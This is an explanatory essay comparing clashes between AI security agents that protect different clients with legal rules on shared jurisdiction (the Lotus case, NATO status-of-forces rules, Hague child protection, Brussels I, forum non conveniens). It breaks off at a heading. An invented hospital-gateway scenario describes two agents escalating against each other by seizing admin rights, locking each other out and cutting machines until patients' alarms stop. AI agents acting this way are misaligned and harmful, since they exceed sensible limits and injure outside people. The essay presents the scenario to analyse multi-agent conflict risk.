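# Conflicts between AI systems that protect different clients, and whether the rules states use for shared jurisdiction could contain them

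## AI systems bound to one client, and how two of them come into conflict

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats the process. Companies, public bodies and individuals use some of these agents to protect themselves, for example by watching a network for intruders or guarding a bank account against fraud. When two agents that protect different clients act on the same server, account or patient, each can harm the other's client without breaking its own rules. States face a similar problem when two governments have lawful authority over the same matter, and they have developed legal rules to manage it. Whether similar rules would work for AI systems depends partly on how their conflicts begin.

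### One client and nobody else

An AI system's client is the person or body whose interests the system is meant to protect. Lawyers and most of the technical literature call the client the "principal". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty. The principal agrees that the agent shall act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. The definition refers to persons, so as written it does not cover software, but its combination of control and loyalty describes an AI system and its client well enough.

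A protective AI is an AI system that can act, rather than only advise, to keep its client from harm. Such systems already exist in computer security. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that 85.7% of defensive systems can execute some actions, compared with 100% of offensive ones. Developers mostly confine the defensive systems to lower-risk work, such as sorting alerts or running predefined repair procedures. Cutting off a machine that another organisation depends on is riskier than these tasks.

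A protective AI is client-bounded if its duty to protect covers only one client or a defined group. Few real systems fit this definition exactly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, points out that the developer, deploying organisation, operator and end user may all have a claim on one agent's behaviour. Some developers also ask their models to consider wider interests. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to help society as well as the people it works for. A security product that runs on such a model may therefore give some weight to outsiders' interests, even though its own mandate doesn't mention them.

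In an invented case, hospital A and home-care firm B, each protected by its own AI, share a data gateway that passes messages between their networks. A's security AI has classified the gateway as probably infected and is about to cut it off, because an infection could spread from there to the wards. B's AI has to keep the gateway running, because B's patients wear alarms at home that send signals through it. Neither system is malfunctioning. The alarms report to an outside server at short, regular intervals, and malware that takes orders from a remote controller can do the same. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of small autonomous defence agents, notes that harmless monitoring and update traffic can have the same raw shape as malware traffic.

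Suppose that waiting an hour exposes the hospital to an expected loss of 50 units, while cutting the gateway causes a loss of 2 to the hospital and 200 to B's patients. A client-bounded AI compares only the hospital's losses, 2 and 50, and cuts the gateway. It would do the same if B's patients stood to lose 2,000. If it gave outsiders' losses a quarter of the weight of its client's, it would count the loss from cutting as 2 + 200/4 = 52, which is more than 50, and wait. Under a purely client-bounded mandate, harm to outsiders counts only indirectly, when a rule forbids the measure or when the harm leads to a lawsuit against the client or loses it a contract.

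There is still a good reason to limit the AI's duty to one client. An AI with a duty to protect everyone would have grounds to intervene in B's affairs whenever it judged this best, on behalf of patients it knows little about, and B would have no power to correct or dismiss it. Confining the duty to A removes those grounds, but it does not confine the AI to A's premises, since a threat to A can start anywhere. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recounts how the Austrian statesman Metternich used the principle that no state may interfere in another to claim a right to supervise the governments of smaller states. He argued that a state's false step at home could disturb its neighbours, and so counted as interference with them. An AI that protects only the hospital could use the same argument to justify watching every supplier's network.

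### Overlap and three kinds of clash

An overlap is a thing, person or decision that two protective AIs are both entitled to act on. The gateway is an overlap if the agreement between A and B allows the hospital to isolate infected equipment and the firm to secure the alarm route. A clash occurs when one AI's action for its client blocks, undoes or harms what the other does for its own client.

Many overlaps never lead to a clash. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases in which an agent receives a task while another task already occupies a resource it needs, provides a usable test for a clash. The new task must succeed when the resource is free, fail or fall short while the other task holds it, and succeed again once the other task releases it. The gateway case meets this test because the alarms get through while the gateway is open, stop when A's AI cuts it, and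 resume when it reopens. Alarms that stop because of flat batteries are only a fault. Xie and colleagues also warn that an agent may be technically able to shut down another party's process without knowing who owns it or whether anyone has authorised the shutdown. In 44.5% of their runs, the agent finished its own task while the other one failed.

In the simplest kind of clash, two measures cannot both take effect, as when one system needs the gateway cut off and the other needs it open. Xie and colleagues find the same structure in file locks, network ports and shared configuration settings, where extra capacity doesn't help because the two claims describe incompatible states. One side has to give way unless one of the measures can change. For example, a gateway that can filter its traffic could resolve the clash by blocking everything except alarm messages.

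One AI's measure may also undo another's after it has taken effect. For example, A's AI might close a connection, B's AI might reopen it, and A's AI might close it again. Each action works when it is taken, so the two can keep repeating this cycle, and the result depends on which acted last. A reversal can also go unnoticed, because software often lets one process overwrite what another has set without raising an error. In an example from *ClashBench*, an agent that needs disk space to install a package empties a downloads folder, deleting a large file that another agent has just finished fetching.

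Other clashes are over money or a scarce resource. If one side needs c₁, the other needs c₂ and the total is C, they clash when c₁ + c₂ > C. A gateway that handles 100 messages a second cannot serve both a security scan that takes 70 and alarms that take 40, but it could serve the alarms and a scan that takes 60. Similarly, two AIs whose clients have each lost 8,000 might trace the stolen money to the same account, which holds only 10,000. These clashes leave more room for a settlement than clashes over whether something is on or off, because a quantity can be divided. Electricity supply is a close parallel. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) proposes three methods, which are direct negotiation, a mediator and a fixed procedure, and applies them to a power grid on which separately designed agents make competing proposals and may not fully disclose their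 aims.

### The security dilemma at the gateway

A clash can escalate, as each side answers the other's last measure with a stronger one, even when both sides want only to be safe. Scholars of international relations call the mechanism behind this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Jervis contrasts it with ordinary life, where bars on a window worry only burglars. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid any other country's coast or cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

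A conflict at the gateway could begin before A's AI has disconnected anything. As a precaution, A's AI gives itself administrator rights on the gateway so that it can isolate it within seconds if the infection spreads. The hospital part-owns the gateway and is entitled to do this. B's AI detects a new account that can silence every alarm. It can see what the account can do but not why it was created, so it classifies the account as a threat, deletes it and changes the passwords. B's duty to secure the alarm route covers these actions.

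The suspect machine has now locked the hospital out, which is also what an intruder would do to keep control of it. A's AI blocks B's maintenance addresses at the hospital's firewall, as its mandate allows. B's AI can no longer manage the gateway, so it moves the alarms to a reserve route through a second hospital machine, which the contract provides for emergencies. To A's AI this looks like the infection spreading, so it cuts off both machines, and the alarms stop. Although no single step broke a rule, the hospital has lost two machines and its working relationship with the firm, and the firm has lost contact with its patients.

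Much of the conflict comes from what A's AI infers from the lockout. Suppose it had put the chance of infection at 20%, and an intruder in control of the gateway would lock the hospital out nine times in ten. Its new estimate then depends on how often it expects a clean gateway to do the same. If it allows for a defensive response by B's AI and puts that at 30%, Bayes' rule raises the chance of infection to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. If it treats its own access as obviously harmless and expects a clean gateway to lock the hospital out only 2% of the time, the chance rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.016), or 92%. Jervis describes this error among statesmen, who assume that the other side knows their intentions are peaceful and so take any objection as proof of aggression. He gives the example of a 1949 Senate hearing where Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, suggested that only a guilty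 nation could feel threatened by the NATO treaty.

An AI can also make the opposite error and trust an attacker. Jervis recounts that British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had only limited grievances and tried to reassure him. If malware controls the gateway, an AI that blames every lockout on a nervous partner leaves the wards exposed. Advice to be less suspicious therefore won't work in every case.

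Jervis looks instead at what makes the dilemma mild or severe. It is mild when each side can tell defensive measures from offensive ones and when defending is easier than attacking. The gateway meets neither condition, because the same administrator rights can be used to contain an infection or to shut out a partner, and whoever changes the passwords first wins control. The dilemma is also milder when a state can survive a surprise, because it can then wait and see. If the alarms had a second path over the mobile network, B's AI could leave the new account alone until somebody had explained it.

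In Jervis's account, the dilemma arises because no authority stands above states to enforce a bargain. The comparison seems imperfect because A and B have a contract and courts, but it fits better when the systems act at machine speed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, that an organisation often cannot reverse on its own the commitments its agent has made to another organisation, and that contractual and legal remedies work at human speed. The exchange at the gateway could be over in a minute, too fast for those remedies to stop it.

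### Agents with different owners in the surveys of multi-agent risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these surveys, distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. They expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become more capable, but conflict may get worse because a more capable agent pursues its side's advantage more effectively. But they also say AI systems could find settlements that people would miss, monitor agreements, or mediate.

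They define conflict more narrowly than a clash, as an outcome where at least one side could do better without the other doing worse. A full shutdown of the gateway qualifies if a filter would have protected the hospital just as well and let the alarms through. The two claims on the stolen money don't qualify as long as the whole 10,000 reaches the two clients. A better search for solutions would help with the gateway, but settling the claims on the money requires a rule or a bargain about who bears the loss.

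*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents that are safe one by one can form an unsafe system. The paper acknowledges that few people have yet observed the threats it describes in practice, and much of it is about attackers and secret collusion, neither of which is needed in the gateway case. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) predicts that agents pursuing their own users' objectives will clash over limited resources, and suggests that a platform could respond with allocation caps or priority queues. This presupposes a platform whose owner sets the rules for everyone, which A and B do not have.

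The Australian study by Reid and colleagues comes closest to the gateway case. They distinguish three settings: systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share an agreed framework, and open settings with no common governor. An organisation can leave the first group without noticing, because a supplier or customer starts using an agent. Once the agents belong to different organisations, neither side can inspect the other's agent, and in open settings an agent can no longer tell whether its counterpart is clumsy or hostile. For shared frameworks, they recommend a clause on how to resolve disputes, because otherwise each principal can claim that its own agent acted correctly, and at the gateway both claims would be true.

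There is little research on escalation itself. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that the means of preventing it are limited when agents adapt to one another, and cites work that would require explicit authorisation for irreversible actions. Field evidence is even scarcer, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge, partly because organisations do not disclose their failures. The surveys argue convincingly that good behaviour by each agent is not enough, but they give little indication of how often two protective AIs will come into conflict.

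*MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that belong to different principals, points out that when one owner's agents disagree, the owner decides, but nobody has that power over both A's AI and B's AI. Their dispute has to be settled by an agreement between the two clients, a policy they adopted beforehand, or an arbiter whom both accept.

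## How states share authority over the same matter: concurrent jurisdiction and comity

The laws of two or more states often cover the same person or event. Governments sometimes agree by treaty which state acts first. Where no treaty applies, a court may hold back out of comity, the practice of deferring to another state's acts, or recognizing them, without being strictly obliged to.

### Grounds for claiming authority

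Jurisdiction is a state's lawful authority to make rules for people, try them and enforce the result. Its most basic ground is territory, since a state governs what happens on its own soil. Nationality extends a state's authority to what its citizens do abroad. A state may also claim authority over an act abroad that has effects at home or that threatens the state itself, as spying and forging its currency do. Some states also punish crimes committed against their citizens abroad, a ground that other states have disputed.

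These grounds overlap easily. Suppose a Canadian living in France forges American passports and sells them in Spain. France can claim the case because he forged them there, Spain because he sold them there, Canada because he is Canadian, and the United States because the forgeries undermine its border control. All four have concurrent jurisdiction, meaning lawful authority over the same matter at the same time.

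Only one of them can arrest him, though. A state may apply its law to events abroad, but it may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, called this the "first and foremost restriction" international law places on states. If the forger is in Paris, the other three governments have to ask France to hand him over. Two AIs with administrator rights on the same gateway can both act on it, with no border to limit either one.

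### The *Lotus* case

The leading judgment on concurrent jurisdiction came out of a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turks. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and the captain of the *Boz-Kourt* without first telling the French consul-general. A Turkish court sentenced Demons to 80 days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds, and gave the captain a slightly heavier sentence. France protested, and the two governments agreed to submit the question of jurisdiction to the international court.

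The outcome depended largely on which side had to prove its case. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey. Its judges reasoned that international law comes from the consent of independent states, so nobody may presume restrictions on them, and they found no rule against the prosecution. France pointed out that criminal trials after collisions hardly ever took place outside the flag state, the state whose flag the ship flies. The judges answered that restraint becomes binding custom only when states hold back because they believe they must.

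The court also held that the negligence on the *Lotus* and the deaths on the *Boz-Kourt* were legally inseparable, so each state could try the whole incident. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case. One dissenter, Judge Moore, objected only to the prosecution's link with a Turkish law under which Turkey claimed authority over crimes against Turks abroad.

The judges did not rank the two claims. Turkey tried Demons because his ship was bound for a Turkish port, and if it had been bound for Marseille, France could have tried him instead. The judgment did not protect him from a second trial in France.

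States later reversed the result for collisions. Under the 1952 *International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules Relating to Penal Jurisdiction*, which now has 72 parties, only two states may prosecute someone after a collision or other "incident of navigation" on the high seas: the flag state of the accused's own ship and the state of which the accused is a national. A 1958 treaty on the high seas repeated this rule, as does Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS, 1982). Turkey could not have tried Demons under it. Some overlap remains, because France and Panama can both prosecute a French officer on a Panamanian ship.

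Serdy (2026) defends the *Lotus* judgment, which most international lawyers now reject. He does not object to concurrent jurisdiction itself, but worries that a state with only a weak link to an event might act quickly and displace the law and courts of a state with a stronger one. He also points out that the reasoning in *Lotus* has resurfaced. In 2012, Italian marines guarding the tanker *Enrica Lexie* shot two Indian fishermen off India's coast, having mistaken them for pirates. An arbitral tribunal held in 2020 that this was not an incident of navigation, because the marines had no part in setting the ship's course or speed. Article 97 therefore did not apply, and India and Italy had concurrent jurisdiction. The tribunal still barred India from trying the marines, because they had immunity as Italian officials, but held that Italy owed India compensation.

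### Soldiers stationed abroad

Governments that expect the same overlap to recur can rank their claims beforehand, as the NATO countries did for troops stationed on one another's territory. An American soldier who assaults a German in Germany breaks both American military law and German criminal law. Under Article VII of the *Status of Forces Agreement* (1951), if an act is an offence under only one state's law, that state has exclusive jurisdiction. If it is an offence under both, the sending state, whose forces the soldier belongs to, has the primary right to prosecute when the offence harms only that state's property, security or personnel, or arises from official duty. In all other cases the host state has the primary right.

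A state with the primary right must give "sympathetic consideration" to the other state's request for a waiver if the other state considers the case particularly important. If it decides not to prosecute, it must notify the other state as soon as practicable, so that the other can prosecute. Both states must help with arrests and evidence, whichever of them holds the trial. Once one state has tried someone under these rules and acquitted or punished them, the other may not try them again for the same offence in the same territory, although the sending state may still discipline its own soldier.

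The victim's state usually has the first right to prosecute. When one American soldier robs another in Germany, the United States has priority, and Germany has little at stake. The rule on official duty works differently, because it can bring the state that protects the accused into conflict with the state that protects the victim. If an American soldier on duty runs over a German civilian, the United States has the first right to try the soldier. Its Defense Department also has a stated policy of protecting the soldier's rights before foreign courts.

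Compensation softens this result, because the family's award does not depend on which state prosecutes. Under Article VIII, the host settles the victim's claim as it would if its own forces had done the damage. If one sending state alone is responsible, it pays 75% of the cost and the host pays 25%. Germany would pay a family awarded 80,000 the full amount, and the United States would reimburse Germany 60,000.

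Article VII does not name anyone to decide whether an act was part of official duty. In 1957 this question caused a crisis between the United States and Japan, which had a similar agreement. William Girard, an American soldier guarding a machine gun on a firing range, killed a Japanese woman who was collecting spent cartridge cases. His commanders certified that he had acted on duty, but Japan disagreed. The US government gave way, the US Supreme Court allowed the handover, and a Japanese court gave Girard a suspended sentence.

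Host states have responded very differently to requests to waive jurisdiction. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing *Operation of Article VII, NATO Status of Forces Treaty* (1962), American officials reported that NATO hosts had waived jurisdiction in 58.83% of cases involving US service members in the previous reporting year. Apart from one waiver by a village court, Turkey kept refusing, saying its legislation gave it no power to waive. The worldwide rate reached 70.45% in 1962–63, according to a later U.S. Senate hearing. At the committee's 1966 hearing of the same title, officials attributed the rise mainly to a supplementary agreement with Germany, which made waiver automatic and let Germany recall a case only when major interests of its justice system required it.

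*Some Criminal Offenses Committed Overseas By DOD Civilians Are Not Being Prosecuted* (1979), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, shows how often host states waived jurisdiction. Leaving out traffic offences, Germany waived 99.4% of the cases in which it had the primary right in 1977, compared with 30.6% for Britain and 9.3% for the Philippines. Japan also waived by default, but its rate was only 57.6%. A default in favour of waiver therefore seems to matter a good deal, though a host can still take back the cases it wants.

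GAO found no instance of the United States waiving its own right in favour of a host. It also traced how American commanders handled cases that one Asian host released to them over four months. They took formal action in 45.1% of cases of black-marketeering and similar economic offences, but in only 15.2% of simple assaults. GAO concluded that the United States seemed to prosecute more often when its own interests had suffered. The Defense Department denied being lax, and witnesses were often unwilling to testify after accepting a cash settlement, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Another Asian host reduced its waivers from over 91% of cases in 1972 to 54.6% in 1977. GAO could not say that American inaction was the cause, but it warned that dissatisfied hosts might start keeping more cases.

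The scheme was also meant only for peacetime. Officials said at the 1962 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that American negotiators had told their allies from the beginning that if war broke out, the United States would end the arrangement and insist on exclusive jurisdiction over its troops.

### Children with ties to two countries

Authorities in two states can more easily share a case when both have a duty to protect the same person. Under the 1996 Hague Child Protection Convention, whose jurisdiction rules Britain reproduces in its *Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982*, the authorities of the state where a child habitually lives take the lead. They can decide, for example, who looks after the child or whether the child should have an operation. The convention does not define habitual residence, but according to the practical handbook of the HCCH, the Hague organisation behind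 the convention, authorities should determine it from the facts of each case. When the child's habitual residence changes, the lead passes to the new state, but existing measures remain in force until its authorities replace them.

Suppose a girl who lives in state A falls ill on holiday in state B. She needs surgery at once, and nobody can reach her parents for consent. Article 11 of the convention allows B's authorities to take any necessary measures without asking A first, because she is present there and the case is urgent. Their order lapses once A's authorities have taken the measures the situation requires, not when A merely objects or opens a file. The girl therefore stays protected until A acts, and B does not gain lasting control over her care.

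The state with the lead may not be the one that knows most about the child, so it can ask another state with a substantial connection to the child, such as the one where the parents are divorcing, to take over. The other state can also ask for the case, but it may take over only if the lead authority accepts, and silence does not count as acceptance. The convention also contains a *lis pendens* rule, under which one authority normally holds back while another with jurisdiction is already considering corresponding measures.

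A parent could try to exploit the residence rule by taking the child abroad. Article 7 therefore leaves the lead with the old state until the child has acquired a habitual residence in the new one and either everyone with custody rights has accepted the move or the child has settled there. Settlement counts only if the child has lived there for at least a year since those with custody rights knew, or should have known, where the child was, and no request for return made during that year is still pending. Until the lead passes, the new state may act only in an emergency. According to the HCCH handbook, the aim is to deny the abductor any advantage in jurisdiction.

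In one of the handbook's invented examples, a mother takes her child to her home country without the father's agreement and later asks a court there for custody. The judges contact the court in the country she left, learn that the father's request for the child's return is pending, and dismiss her application. The other court then allows her to move and arranges contact for the father. The parents want opposite things, but both courts are supposed to serve the same child. The gateway is closer to the case of the soldier and the injured civilian, because the two AIs at the gateway protect different clients.

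### People with two nationalities

Under diplomatic protection, a state takes up an injury to its citizen as a claim against the state responsible, so someone with two nationalities has two possible protectors. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, adopted articles on the subject, which are not a treaty.

If a third country injures a person who is both French and Canadian, Article 6 allows France and Canada to claim separately or together. The commission did not rank the two states, although it recognized that problems could arise if one waived its claim while the other pressed on, or if one claimed again after the other had obtained compensation. It thought such situations too varied to codify and left them to the general principles of law on joint claims.

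Canada might instead want to bring a claim against France on behalf of the same person. Article 7 forbids this unless the person's Canadian nationality is predominant, both at the time of the injury and when Canada presents the claim. The commission's commentary lists evidence such as residence, family life, work, taxation and military service, none of which is decisive by itself. A 1930 Hague convention on nationality barred such claims altogether.

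The predominance test owes much to the *Mergé* case of 1955. The United States sought compensation from Italy for a piano and other belongings that Florence Mergé, a citizen of both countries, had lost in the war. A conciliation commission accepted that a dominant American nationality would have justified the claim, but found that hers was not dominant. The test protects Italy from constant foreign supervision of its own citizens, and still leaves a remedy for people whose main ties are to another country. It also invites argument in close cases, because two governments can weigh the same person's ties differently.

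### Comity and reciprocity

In many overlaps, no treaty ranks the claims, so courts must decide how far to respect another state's acts. In *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895), the liquidator of a French firm asked American courts to enforce a French judgment against two New York merchants. The US Supreme Court described comity as more than courtesy but less than an absolute obligation. By five votes to four, it refused to treat the judgment as conclusive, because French courts would have re-examined the merits of an American one. In *Ritchie v. McMullen*, decided the same day, it gave full effect to a Canadian judgment because Canadian courts did the same for American judgments.

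Reciprocity gives a state a reason to respect foreign judgments, since its own judgments will otherwise carry less weight abroad. But the burden falls on private parties such as the French firm, which had won its case and had no control over how French courts treated foreigners. Chief Justice Melville Fuller argued in dissent that the merchants had already had their case heard, and that the government, not judges, should decide whether to retaliate against France. Most American states have since dropped the reciprocity condition.

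### Weighing one state's interests against another's

Deciding whether a state's law should apply to foreign conduct is harder than enforcing a finished judgment. In the 1970s, American courts began to weigh the interests of the states involved, and the American Law Institute set out the best-known version of this approach in section 403 of its *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law* (1987). Under section 403, a state that has grounds for jurisdiction still may not exercise it unreasonably. The factors include the conduct's links to each state, the importance of the regulation, people's justified expectations and the likelihood of conflict with another state's rules. If both states could reasonably regulate the conduct but their rules conflict, each must weigh both states' interests and should defer if the other state's interest is clearly greater.

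If each court defers only when the other state's interest is "clearly" greater, both may go ahead. Suppose a court defers only if the foreign interest is more than *k* times its own. If *k* is 1.5 and the two interests are worth 10 and 14, the court with the smaller interest goes ahead because 14 is less than 15, and the other court goes ahead because its interest is larger. This happens whenever the larger interest is no more than *k* times the smaller. A court that exaggerates its own state's interest widens the range of cases in which both proceed, just as a higher *k* would. A fixed priority rule always selects one state if both read it the same way, but it may select the one with less at stake.

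In *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), Judge Malcolm Wilkey argued that judges have no good way to measure political interests against each other, and that a national court can hardly be neutral about its own government's policies. He found no decision using the weighing test in which an American court gave up jurisdiction where the United States had more than a minimal interest. Later that year, in *Timberlane*, a federal appeals court weighed the interests and declined a case about an alleged plot against an American-owned timber business in Honduras. But the court thought the effect on American trade was very small, so the case is weak evidence against Wilkey's view.

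The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). American states and private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, who sell insurance to insurers, of conspiring to restrict the cover available in the United States. The reinsurers replied that British law permitted their conduct. Justice David Souter, for a majority of five, held that there was no true conflict because the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. Comity therefore gave no reason to decline the case. Justice Antonin Scalia, for the other four, answered that two laws conflict whenever they lead to different results, and that Britain's closer connection should have prevailed under section 403. On the majority's view, courts do not defer to a state's deliberate choice to permit something.

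Eleven years later, in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the Court showed more restraint. Vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and buyers in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in the United States, where successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Several foreign governments objected. They also wanted to protect buyers, but they relied on leniency programmes to persuade cartel members to confess. Large American awards might discourage those confessions. The Court ruled unanimously that the American statute did not cover foreign harm that was independent of any harm in the United States. It rejected the buyers' proposal that judges consider comity case by case as too complex to be workable.

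*Empagran* is a better answer to Wilkey than *Timberlane*. The Court limited the reach of US law in a case where American buyers had also been harmed. Foreign governments had explained their interests in written briefs, so the Court did not have to guess at them. It also set the limit for a whole class of claims, which leaves judges less room to favour the home side in a particular dispute. The evidence of bias therefore counts more against case-by-case weighing than against comity in general.

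The American Law Institute moved in a similar direction in its *Restatement (Fourth)* (2018). It concluded that states' practice did not support a duty under international law to weigh interests in every case. It required a genuine connection between a state and what it regulates, and kept reasonableness as a guide to interpreting American statutes. Congress can override that guide by making a statute's reach clear.

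## How states settle which court proceeds and whose law applies

Comity leaves much to each court's judgment, so many states also use more definite rules for private lawsuits that cross borders. Which court hears a case and whose law applies are separate questions, because a court does not always apply its own state's law. A Paris court, for example, may decide a contract dispute under German law.

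### The first-filed rule in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), known as the Brussels I Recast, contains a strict counterpart to the *lis pendens* rule for children's cases, covering most civil and commercial lawsuits. If the same parties bring the same cause of action in two member states, Article 29 requires every court except the first to suspend its case, even if nobody asks it to. Once the first court has established its jurisdiction, the others must drop the case without considering whether they could handle it better.

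The rule works only if everyone agrees on which suit came first, and national laws differ on when a case begins. Article 32 therefore sets a common starting point, usually the moment the claimant lodges the papers with the court. If one firm lodges a claim in France on 3 March and its opponent lodges one in Germany on 5 March, the French court is first, even if the French papers take weeks to reach the other side. The claimant loses this priority if it fails to take the steps needed to notify the defendant. In countries where the defendant must receive the papers before the court does, the case starts when the authority responsible for delivery receives them. Each court or authority must record the date but does not have to record the hour, so the record may not show which of two suits lodged on the same day came first.

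The courts also need to agree on what counts as the same dispute. In *Gubisch v Palumbo* (1987), a German manufacturer sued in Germany for the price of a machine, while its Italian customer asked a court in Rome to rule that the contract had no effect. The EU's Court of Justice treated these as the same dispute because both depended on whether the contract was binding. In *The Tatry* (1994), it held that a claim for damages and a request for a ruling that nothing is owed are also the same dispute. Under a narrower definition, a party could escape the rule by rewording its claim. But the broad definition lets someone who expects to be sued file first and choose the court.

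When the cases are merely related, Article 30 lets the second court suspend its case or, in some circumstances, give it up so that the first court can hear both. For example, two buyers in different countries might sue the same manufacturer over the same defect. The parties differ, but separate judgments might contradict each other.

The strict rule applies only between member states. If an earlier suit is pending outside the EU, Article 33 allows a court to suspend its case if it expects a judgment it could recognize and considers the delay necessary for the proper administration of justice. It can resume if the foreign court is unlikely to finish within a reasonable time. Inside the EU, the second court must wait even if the first is slow, as an Austrian clothing supplier discovered.

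### *Gasser* and the Italian torpedo

Erich Gasser GmbH, of Dornbirn in Austria, had sold children's clothing to MISAT, a company in Rome, for several years before their relationship broke down. On 19 April 2000, MISAT asked a court in Rome to rule that the contract was over and that MISAT had not broken it, and to award MISAT damages. Gasser sued in Feldkirch, Austria, on 4 December over unpaid invoices. Its invoices had always named the courts of Dornbirn, and Gasser argued that MISAT had accepted this by never objecting. MISAT denied that the companies had agreed on any court.

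The Feldkirch court suspended its case. On appeal, a court in Innsbruck asked the Court of Justice whether a court the parties had chosen could go ahead even if another court had received the case first, and whether it mattered that Italian courts were generally slow. The British government supported Gasser. It warned that debtors often sue first in a slow court to keep their creditors waiting, and proposed an exception for cases where the first suit was brought in bad faith and the first court had not ruled on its jurisdiction within a reasonable time. Gasser suggested fixed limits of six months for a first ruling on jurisdiction and a year for a final one.

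In *Gasser* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Communities rejected these exceptions and held that priority depends only on the order in which the parties sued. Both courts apply the same rules on jurisdiction, so the Austrian court was in no better position than the Roman one to decide whether the clause was valid. The judges also feared that letting each court judge whether another was too slow would create uncertainty in a system that depends on states trusting one another's courts. Their decision came more than three and a half years after MISAT had sued, and it settled only which court should rule on jurisdiction first, not whether MISAT had acted in bad faith or whether the clause was binding. But even a claimant who knowingly sues in the wrong court would have priority until that court declines the case.

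Lawyers call this tactic the Italian torpedo. *Choice of Court Agreements and Brussels I Recast* traces the name to Mario Franzosi, who in 1997 described how a party could block lawsuits elsewhere in Europe by suing first in a slow court. A debtor that owes 1 million, earns 8% a year on the money and expects to pay 3% interest if it loses gains 50,000 from each year of delay. The creditor may also accept a poor settlement because it cannot afford to wait.

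The EU fixed part of the rule in its 2012 regulation. Under Article 31(2), once a party has sued in the court named in an exclusive choice-of-court agreement, every other court must suspend its case until the chosen court rules that the agreement gives it no jurisdiction. Under the preamble, the chosen court can proceed even if the other court has not yet suspended its own case. If Gasser sued today, the Austrian court could examine the clause without waiting for the court in Rome.

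This exception does not help a creditor who has no such agreement. It also does not apply when the parties rely on conflicting agreements, so the first-filed rule applies again. David Kenny and Rosemary Hennigan doubt whether it covers suits that are related but not identical. A party could also try to misuse the exception by suing in a second court under a clause that the other side never accepted, which would hold up the first court until the second had examined the clause.

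The American Law Institute proposed a different fix in its 2008 principles for intellectual property disputes. If a likely defendant asks a court to rule that it is not liable, that request does not count as the first suit and gains it no priority. The first court to receive a claim for an actual remedy only coordinates the cases, and may send them to a better-placed court or divide the work. A court that has paused its own case may resume it if the first court takes longer than similar cases take in the paused court. The institute acknowledged that giving control to the first court encourages parties to race to sue. It thought a standing body should ideally coordinate the cases, but a set of principles could not create one.

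Arbitration is another weak point, because the Brussels regulation does not cover it. A first-filed rule gives little protection when one of the two bodies hearing a dispute does not have to follow it. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, arbitrators in London ruled that its insurer did not have to pay Spain unless the shipowner paid first, while Spanish courts held the insurer liable for up to $1 billion. The European Commission has since suggested that a future review could consider a *lis pendens* rule to prevent such contradictions, according to *The European Commission Issues Its Report* (2025), from the European Association of Private International Law.

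### Choosing the better-placed court

Courts in Britain, the United States and several other common-law countries can instead use *forum non conveniens*. *Resolving conflicts*, an article about the search for a global agreement, describes this as an originally Scottish doctrine that lets a court decline a case because the appropriate place for the trial is abroad. In England, since the *Spiliada* case (1987), the defendant has had to show that another available court is clearly more appropriate. The claimant can then keep the case in England by showing that it would not get justice in the other court.

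*Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) arose from the crash of a small Pennsylvania-built plane in the Scottish Highlands, which killed the pilot and five passengers, all Scottish. The passengers' estates sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, openly preferring American law. The US Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to dismiss the case in favour of Scotland, where most of the evidence on the crash was easier to obtain. It held that courts should normally give little weight to the foreign law being less generous, unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it is no remedy at all.

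This approach stops a torpedo, because suing early does not guarantee a hearing. But the decision about where a case is heard can also settle the whole dispute. David Robertson, an American law professor, surveyed lawyers in cases dismissed on this ground and reported in 1987 that fewer than 4% of the cases had reached trial abroad. This suggests that a dismissal seldom just moves the trial to another country, though some of the other claimants may have received settlements, which are common in all litigation.

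Two judges can also disagree about which court should hear the same case. If each considers their own court more suitable, both cases continue, and if each prefers the other's, the claimant may have nowhere to sue. The Court of Justice was worried about predictability when it rejected the doctrine in *Owusu v Jackson* (2005). A British man who was paralysed while swimming in Jamaica had sued the owner of the holiday villa where he was staying, who lived in England. The court held that English judges could not decline the claim against the owner on the ground that Jamaica was a better place to hear it.

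### The Hague draft

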